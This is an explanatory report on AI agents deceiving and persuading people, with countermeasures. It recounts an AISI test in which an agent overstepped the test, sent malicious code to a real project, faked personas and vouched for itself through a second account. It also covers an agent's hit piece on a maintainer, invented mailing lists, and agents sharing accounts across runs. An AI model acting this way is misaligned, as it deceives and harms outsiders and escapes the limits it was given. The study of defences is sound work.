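The best-documented case happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could break into computer systems. Each agent had to find something, such as a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against outside targets on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

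Most of the actions were part of one long attempt by a Mythos 5 agent. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that after the intended methods failed, the agent found a real open-source software project and wrongly assumed it was part of the simulated network. The agent submitted a code change to the project with malicious code hidden in it. The plan needed approval from the project's maintainers, who had no connection with the test.

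The agent looked up the project's two maintainers, invented several people to persuade them, and emailed both under false names. When a user of GitHub, the website where the project shares its code, publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it from one account. Using a second account, it then claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for the "independent verification", according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it timed the endorsement to look like independent feedback. This was synthetic consensus on a tiny scale, with two fake accounts addressing two maintainers and anyone else following the discussion.

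The attempt failed when a maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. One member of the public ran the code, but was already suspicious of it and used an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, but adds that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

### What the agent had to go on

AISI told the agent to solve the challenge and never told it to deceive anyone. AISI also didn't tell it to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave safely needed that instruction.

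Several of AISI's other choices made the attempt easier. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and had no real-time monitoring. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI warns that it saw only a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

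"You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Human hackers routinely deceive people to get into systems, so the agent may have treated deception as part of the job. That makes the case weaker evidence about agents with everyday tasks, such as getting a grid connection for a solar park, where nobody has asked them to break into anything.

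Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was more worried. He told the magazine that models from several developers had used methods their operators hadn't authorised, even though the developers had billions of dollars in incentives to prevent it. But most of those other incidents provide little evidence about manipulation. In the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed shortly before, the agents attacked computer systems and did not deceive people, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

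It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the maintainers were real. Its reasoning described them as part of the simulation, but described other users in the same discussion as real people. Outsiders can see only a smaller model's summary of this reasoning. At one point the smaller model refused to continue, saying it wouldn't help with plans involving social engineering (deceiving people to get access to a system). If the agent thought the maintainers were invented, the case shows that it could plan a deception, but shows less about its willingness to deceive people it believed were real.

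Anthropic tested this by restarting the agent from one point in the transcript and letting it continue. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. When the researchers edited the agent's notes before the attack began to warn it that it could harm real people, Mythos 5's rate fell from 83% to 13%. Warnings made little difference once the attack was under way. The agent stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", because the agent treated its own earlier progress notes as proof that the plan was sound.

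AISI ran its own follow-up and found that telling the model its target was a real outsider did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. The model sometimes stated that an attack would be harmful and continued anyway. These results make it less likely that the agent would have stopped if it had known its target was real. They don't fully settle the matter, since a model can be told that people are real and still not accept it. AISI found that Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated and used this to justify continuing.

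AISI had also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but its scope was still undecided in August. The two analyses published on 23 October came from AISI, which ran the original test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made. Agents in later runs found and used these accounts. AISI had not set the agents up to cooperate, so they did on their own a small part of what a botnet operator would otherwise have to organise.

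### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners who wanted to learn.

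According to Willison, the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which named Shambaugh, accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The complaint had some basis, since the rule does exclude an agent working alone, but the post attacked Shambaugh personally for applying it.

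The post failed to get the code accepted, if that was its aim. The developers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. The post does seem to have persuaded some other readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post instead of to his account or the original discussion.

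That is some evidence that the post influenced people, but the figure is an estimate by Shambaugh, who was the post's target. People who comment may also differ from people who only read. Some of the agent's supporters probably disliked rules against AI code before they read the post, and people who already agreed with the agent may have been more likely to share its version. So even if 25% of comments sided with the agent, that doesn't mean the post changed the minds of 25% of readers.

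The post also drew readers because the dispute was unusual. An ordinary complaint about rejected code would interest few people outside the project, but several news outlets covered this one. One of them, Ars Technica, published quotes attributed to Shambaugh and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. An agent that used the same tactic today might get much less attention because the tactic would no longer be new.

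### What Rathbun's operator had asked for

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of Shambaugh's fourth post on the affair, includes the operator's statement. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment from someone, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

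The operator says they did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and did not read the post before it appeared. They left the agent running for six days afterwards. If that account is true, the operator gave the agent a blog and the freedom to respond, and the agent chose whom to attack and how.

The agent's configuration may have pushed it in that direction. It ran on OpenClaw, software for setting up one's own agents. OpenClaw describes each agent's personality in a file that both the operator and the agent can edit, and this agent's file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator said they couldn't tell which version of the model had introduced or changed some of these lines. A commenter there thought this sounded like an excuse made up afterwards.

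Outsiders can't check what instructions the agent was given. AISI had the records of its own agents, but the evidence in this case comes from an anonymous person who had good reason to play down their own part. People have also passed off their own writing as the work of agents. 404 Media found a great deal of clearly human activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. Shambaugh thought it entirely possible that a person had asked for the attack, but argued that this would change little because the agent was willing to carry it out.

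### Agents told to raise money or gather a crowd

The AI Village is a public project run by AI Digest in which several agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue a shared goal while people watch online. AI Digest has twice told the agents to raise money for charity. It has also had them organise events, and the agents helped choose that goal the first time. It was clear from the start that the agents would need people for these goals, and they said openly that they were AI.

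| Project | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, 2025 | $1,984 | Viewers could chat with the agents and advise them |
| Event for 100 people, 2025 | 23 people came | Viewers, staff and a volunteer host |
| Fundraiser, 2026 | $510 from 17 donors | One active supporter sent suggestions; staff had to approve unsolicited outreach |
| Event, 2026 | 15 people came, out of more than 70 who had signed up | An experienced organiser and a budget of $1,000 |

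In the first fundraiser, four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made most of the progress. It set up a donation page, tweeted, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in charity and related causes. Reddit suspended another agent for being a bot. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

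The agents' writing probably didn't persuade many of the donors. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* reports that the forum post had no upvotes when the experiment ended, and raises the possibility that some people may have given out of pity. A year later, Tekofsky (2026) wrote in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most donations had come from people who followed the agents' progress. Many of the donors may have been paying for the entertainment. An organiser's comment on *Season recap of the village* puts computing and infrastructure costs at about $3,700 a month, nearly twice what the agents collected.

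The second fundraiser used much more capable models but raised about a quarter as much as the first. The agents set a goal of $5,000 on their donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026). They produced a 29-page campaign site, two YouTube videos and two games, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), an AI-written summary that may contain errors. They also joined social networks for agents, where most of their promotion reached other AIs. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site, so judging an AI botnet by its number of posts would overstate its success.

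Tekofsky blames the drop mainly on lower public interest. Viewers could no longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The rules had also changed. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), one of the agents' own appeals, quotes a staff member's order that begins "No unsolicited outreach to humans." The agents later received a tool for requesting exceptions, but approval was slow. The $510 is therefore a poor guide to what agents could raise if they could contact anyone, or if they were willing to lie, for example by inventing a sick child.

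### The volunteer in the park

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents planned to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people for the 2025 event. They had trouble with most of the practical work. One agent invented a budget and later a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for the list. By day 20 they still had no venue, and the staff told them to pick a park.

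The day before the event, Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted a single tweet saying that it needed a host. Larissa Schiavo, who worked with an organisation that studies whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, saw the tweet and offered to help. The agent emailed her instructions 15 minutes later. She went to the park with a laptop and an internet connection, read the story aloud and ran the votes on how it should continue.

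This is a harmless version of searching the internet for one willing person. Schiavo was unusually likely to volunteer, and she knew she was helping AI agents. She explains in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she was curious, was free that evening and thought it was worth showing that people could cooperate with AI. Most of those who came were people she knew, such as her boss and her fiancé, or others interested in AI safety. So the agent's tweet brought in one person, and at least part of the audience probably came through her.

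Her account also describes an effect that the agents probably didn't intend. While they waited for her reply, they listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She tries hard not to treat AI systems as people, but the phrase "went straight for my ego", and she wrote to the agents three times within about an hour. She had already volunteered by then, but the flattery may have made her more determined to follow through. A deceptive agent could flatter people this way deliberately, though one person's reaction can't show how well it would work.

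A coincidence that evening would have looked like the agents' greatest success if nobody had asked about it. The agents tried to order cheese pizza to thank Schiavo, but they had no credit card. A few minutes later, a stranger walked up with three cheese pizzas. When asked, he said his running group had bought too much food for a picnic nearby.

The 2026 event had a proper venue, and Schiavo spent a week working for the agents as their organiser. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), another AI-written summary, more than 70 people signed up, some after AI Digest mentioned the event in its newsletter, but only 15 came. Even if all 15 had signed up, about four out of five people who signed up did not come.

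### Truth Terminal and the chatbot personas

Truth Terminal, the AI account that attracted the most money, had a human editor. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, launched it on X in 2024. It was a language model that wrote crude jokes and posts about wanting money, and promoted a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. That July, after exchanging posts with it on X, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, someone else created a cryptocurrency named after the meme, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within weeks, the currency had a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars.

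Ayrey approved the posts, so the results depended partly on his judgement and don't show how the account would have done if it had published everything the model wrote. The coin's market value greatly overstates the money the account itself attracted. It is the latest trading price multiplied by the number of coins, and many buyers probably cared more about reselling at a higher price than about the account's opinions. Andreessen's gift is easier to interpret, because he chose to send money to what he knew was an AI project. But he was very rich and interested in AI, so his gift is weak evidence of how other readers would behave.

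Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* collects cases in which the chatbots had no accounts of their own and users posted the chatbots' messages. After long conversations, often with OpenAI's GPT-4o, some users came to believe that a conscious persona had emerged in the chatbot. They published the persona's messages on Reddit and elsewhere, including manifestos, appeals for AI rights and prompts that other people could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar persona.

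If a persona's messages lead people to post them, and the posts lead others to create similar personas, the pattern can spread without an operator or a plan, like a chain letter. We can't tell from the public posts how much of this the chatbot started, because a user who wants to find a hidden mind may ask leading questions, get the expected answers and publish them. Lopez's cases also leave out people who had similar conversations but didn't post about them. The cases still fit Barnes's expectation that AI would have more influence through long relationships than through a stranger's single post.

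### How often agents try, and how often it works

The AISI incident is well documented, and this one case is enough to show that an agent can deceive outsiders without being told to. Estimating how often this happens also requires counting the times an agent could have done the same and didn't.

AISI's figures come closest to such a count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the runs had been independent, the underlying rate would be between about 11% and 35% (95% confidence interval), but some agents used accounts that others had left behind. The nine runs also include actions that didn't involve deception. The rate comes from a hacking test without the usual filters, so it could be far too high for an agent with an ordinary job.

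The Record reports that AISI has begun searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour. If it finds none, the rate in runs of that kind is probably below about one in 13,000. But many of the runs presumably used older models, so that result would be only weakly reassuring about the newest ones. No comparable count exists for OpenClaw agents, because nobody knows how many of them had code rejected in February 2026 and moved on to the next project.

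The success rate is even less certain. In the AISI case, the agent approached two maintainers and neither approved the code. Two refusals are compatible with almost any success rate, since both maintainers would refuse about 6% of the time even if each had a 75% chance of agreeing. We therefore can't use this case to judge whether the 5% in the gatekeeper calculation is too high or too low.

As with influence operations, the published cases are a biased sample. AISI noticed its agent because of unusual network traffic, and Shambaugh knew immediately that the post was about him, but a maintainer who believes a fake reviewer may never learn that the reviewer was fake. Some failed attempts also go unnoticed, such as a manipulative post that nobody reads.

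In these cases, the agents that got money or help were mostly open about being AI, and the agent that invented people got nothing. This doesn't show that honesty works better, because the agents made very different requests. The open agents asked for small donations or an evening in a park, often from people who enjoyed watching them. The deceptive agent asked strangers to approve malicious code, which would have been hard to get by any method. A fair comparison would require making the same request to similar people, both openly as an AI and under an invented identity.

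## Countermeasures and the tests of them

The wind farm agent needs residents to see its posts, believe them and sign the petition, and a defence can act on any of these steps. A platform can remove the accounts before many people read them, a label or warning can make readers more sceptical, and the council can check a petition before acting on it. Researchers have tested labels and warnings in experiments with thousands of people, but there is less evidence for the other defences.

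### Whether readers can recognise AI text

It would help if readers could recognize AI-written posts on their own. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed people short self-descriptions from dating, job and home-rental profiles, some written by real users and some by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Neither paying them for correct answers nor giving them immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

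Participants often made the same mistakes. They took mentions of family and the word "I" as signs of a human author, although AI texts contained these about as often as human texts did. They took bad grammar as a sign of AI, although texts with grammatical errors were more likely to come from people. Nonsense and repetition were real signs of AI, and a rule that used only these two would have been right 58.8% of the time. That rule has probably become less useful, because newer models write less nonsense.

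Conversation gives people more chances to detect an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which one was the person. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| AI system | Judges who correctly picked the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang | 27% |
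| Llama 3.1 405B, with the same instructions | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without a character to play | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character to play | 64% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 77% |

Judges did worse than chance at telling GPT-4.5 from a human when the model played a character, so they must have noticed some difference between the two and misread it. In 61% of games they made small talk, such as asking about the other participant's day or job. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges did best when they wrote something strange to see how the other participant would react, but few residents would try that on a neighbour.

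Results vary in later tests of how well people spot AI. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish test with 36 games, judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make the AI easier to spot. With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who decided could be from about 34% to 69%. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people who had talked in groups with other people and AIs were right 72% of the time. Having several speakers to compare may have helped them, but the models and their instructions could also explain the higher accuracy.

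Experience doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such tests, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

In all these tests, people knew they were looking for an AI. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) came closer to an ordinary forum. College students discussed an invented ballot measure on a private social network, where they typically met five AI accounts and five members of the research team. The students didn't realise that some accounts were bots, and those who later tried to pick them out were mostly wrong. The sample was small and the paper gives no accuracy figure, so this is weak evidence about how often people miss bots. It does show how easily a bot can make up a past. One bot supported its argument by writing that social media was "where I found my people", which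 the researchers hadn't told it to say.

### Labels and warnings

If readers can't recognise AI text, a platform or a law could require it to be labelled. But a label can make people trust a text less without changing how much it influences their opinions.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how 1,601 Americans' support for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, changed after they read a message by GPT-4o in favour of it. Participants saw a label naming an expert AI as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed less than a fifth of the effect. Nearly 95% of the people who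 saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

Labels can still reduce trust. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. When a line at the end named ChatGPT as the author, readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy. Their support for the policy didn't change detectably, but this may be because the article hadn't persuaded anyone in the first place. The study couldn't check this because every participant read an article.

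Some studies seem to disagree. In one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. But the study recorded only those judgments, not whether the arguments changed people's minds.

A label may fail because it leaves out the most important fact, that someone wants to change the reader's mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with 1,500 UK adults, who each talked to a persuasive chatbot about a policy.

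| What participants saw | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

Participants learned almost nothing new from the simple label, since 98% to 99% of them in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The fuller disclosure halved the effect. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, so people may have reacted to the secrecy as well as to the attempt at persuasion, and the experiment can't separate the two.

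People can be warned about AI persuasion in general even when a covert operator hides its instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants read a short notice, before talking to a persuasive AI, that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one of the experiments, telling people which side the AI would take added no detectable protection.

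When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results on the 100-point scale instead of as percentages, the warning reduced the change by only about 2 points. Their paper hasn't been peer reviewed yet, and they didn't test how long the protection lasts. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

It is also unclear how well a warning would work on a forum. The participants knew which messages came from an AI, and so which ones to doubt. A resident warned that some accounts may be bots doesn't know which ones, and may start to doubt real neighbours too. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI generally, but they didn't measure trust in other people.

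Even if the warning halved the effect of the agent's posts, it might not halve the number of signatures, because most signers could be people who already agree, as in the petition experiments. Making people more sceptical of arguments may do little to stop an opponent of the wind farm from following a link to the petition.

### Detection by platforms

A platform could try to find and remove AI accounts so that readers don't have to judge each post. The obvious method is to run every post through a program that estimates whether an AI wrote it. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) describes how researchers test such programs. They train the program on equal numbers of human and AI replies, then measure how often it is right about replies it hasn't seen.

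Human posts may greatly outnumber AI posts on a real forum, which would make even a good classifier much less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 100,000 posts come from bots, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 900 bot posts and 4,950 human ones. If a platform deleted every flagged post, about 85% of the deleted posts would be by real people.

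The classifier is also designed to detect AI use, not manipulation. A resident may use AI to correct her grammar or translate her post, and a propagandist may write by hand. Yang and Menczer tried text classifiers on the fox8 botnet and found that they couldn't distinguish its accounts from human ones.

A platform can do better by combining evidence from many posts. If it used the same classifier but acted only when at least six of an account's last 20 posts looked like AI, it would catch nearly every bot and wrongly flag only about one human account in 3,000. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. For example, it could misclassify every post by someone who writes unusually formally or always uses a translation program.

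Looking for coordination extends this approach from single accounts to groups. One account that re-posts a story about turbine noise proves nothing, but 30 accounts that repeatedly re-post one another's stories within minutes are unlikely to be acting independently. Even if every post is worded differently, a botnet's accounts have to support the same goal, and that can leave a pattern. For example, the propaganda agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation mostly re-shared one another's posts.

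Real people coordinate too. After a public meeting, 40 members of a residents' group might all post the same link in one evening. A platform can therefore treat coordination as a reason to investigate, but it would need other evidence, such as who created the accounts, to decide whether they are fake.

Measured error rates are rare because nobody usually knows how many bots a platform has missed. The Zurich experiment on Reddit is an exception because the researchers knew how many accounts they had started with. Shadow-bans stopped 21 of the 34 accounts (62%). The experiment did not measure how many real users Reddit bans by mistake, and 34 accounts from one team may not be typical.

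There are better figures for images and video. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had labelled only 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos). When the researchers uploaded AI-made content that still carried standard hidden marks of its origin, the platforms labelled 61% of it. Platforms probably do worse with text, because people can copy it without copying any such marks.

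Labelling only some AI content can do harm, because readers may assume that anything without a label is genuine. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content.

### Procedures for gatekeepers

A gatekeeper doesn't have to work out whether an AI wrote a message. A software maintainer can refuse bad code whoever sent it, as the maintainer did in the AISI incident. It helps to check who is asking, require a second reviewer, and confirm important claims independently.

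An identity check matters most when an agent pretends to be someone the gatekeeper knows. Judging identity by writing style is risky. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), researchers had language models imitate a particular person's messages. Five strangers chose some of the imitations more often than the real messages, while seven acquaintances chose the real messages most often. Knowing someone may help, but the acquaintances knew they were taking a test. The contacts of the impersonated Iranian activist had no warning and apparently noticed nothing. A planning officer who gets an unusual request from a colleague would do better to phone the colleague on a number she already has.

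A second reviewer is more useful when they decide independently of the first. In the gatekeeper calculation, requiring approval from two independent reviewers cut the agent's chance of success from 92% to 12%. If the second reviewer instead tends to trust the first and approves half of whatever the first has approved, the agent's chance is 72%. A project is therefore better protected if the second reviewer examines the code before seeing the first one's opinion.

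The second reviewer also has to be someone the project's maintainers already know. The agent in the AISI incident used one invented person to vouch for another, and an agent could do the same in any project that counts approvals from new accounts.

Independent confirmation means checking the claim with a source that the sender didn't provide. If an email says a study found dangerous noise levels near the turbines, the officer can get the study directly from the institute that supposedly published it, rather than follow the email's link, which may lead to a fake website.

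Gatekeepers are well suited to these procedures because they make relatively few important decisions and usually have a standard to apply, such as whether code is safe or whether an invoice matches an order. A resident who signs a petition doesn't have to meet any standard and is free to sign for a bad reason. Nobody could require 10,000 forum readers to consult a second reviewer before forming an opinion, and few people would want such a rule.

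At the end of the mass route, the council can still check that the 500 signatories exist and live in the town, which would stop an agent from inventing them. This check wouldn't exclude real residents who signed because of a false claim about noise, so the council could also treat the petition as a reason to measure the noise, and base its decision on the result. The false claim would then be much less likely to stop the wind farm.

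The procedures also delay honest requests, and volunteers who maintain software in their spare time may not have a second reviewer. The evidence that the procedures work against AI agents is mostly reasoning and a few cases, so it is much weaker than the evidence on labels. Researchers could test each procedure by sending harmless but improper requests to organisations that had agreed to take part, with and without the procedure in place.

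### Developers' thresholds

Companies that build AI models can test how persuasive or manipulative a model is before they release it. In 2025, two of the largest made different choices about tracking this risk. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe dangers. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

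A company can remove a risk from its list and still work on it. OpenAI has continued to publish reports on influence operations that used its models. But those reports describe misuse that has already begun, whereas a threshold can lead a company to add protections before release. Both frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can revise them.

A threshold for persuasive skill would also miss some of the danger. The worrying part of the AISI incident was that the agent tried to deceive the maintainers at all, and a test of how far a model can move opinions wouldn't reveal that. A company's framework also can't control an operator who runs a freely available model on a home computer.

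### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act covers both manipulation and disclosure. Its main provisions on these subjects took effect at different times.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques | Anyone who supplies or uses the AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| People must learn that they are interacting with an AI | Companies that provide the system | 2 August 2026 |
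| AI output must carry marks that software can read | Companies that provide the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest need a visible label | Those who use the system, except for purely personal purposes | 2 August 2026 |

The ban on manipulation applies only to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A botnet that tricks people out of their savings could meet these conditions. A misleading post about turbines that leads people to sign a petition might not, because a signature may not count as significant harm.

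The disclosure duties apply without proof of harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply them. The law firm William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), reports that they require AI agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that breaks the disclosure duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

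If the wind farm agent followed these rules, its posts would say that it was an AI working for a solar company. Judging by the experiments, saying that it was an AI would change few opinions. Saying who it worked for might do more, because residents could guess why a solar company opposed a wind farm. But the rules don't require the agent to reveal its goal or instructions, and the more effective disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment included that information.

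The rule on public-interest text exempts text that a person has properly reviewed and for which an identifiable person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A superficial check isn't enough, according to William Fry. The law's requirements are less certain when an agent doesn't write anything. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, which appeared before the final guidelines, pointed out that people could mistake an agent's likes and shares for real human opinion, but found it unclear whether such actions need a label.

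The United States has no equivalent federal law on labels. Congress considered two labelling bills in 2023 but passed neither, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Doshi and colleagues say it is unclear how the state would enforce this law. The law also may not cover the wind farm petition, since signing a petition to a council isn't voting in an election.

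Disclosure laws work best on companies that can be found and fined. They may lead a developer to build agents that identify themselves by default, which would help when an agent starts posting without instructions. A foreign intelligence service that already hides its identity is unlikely to obey a law that requires it to label its posts.
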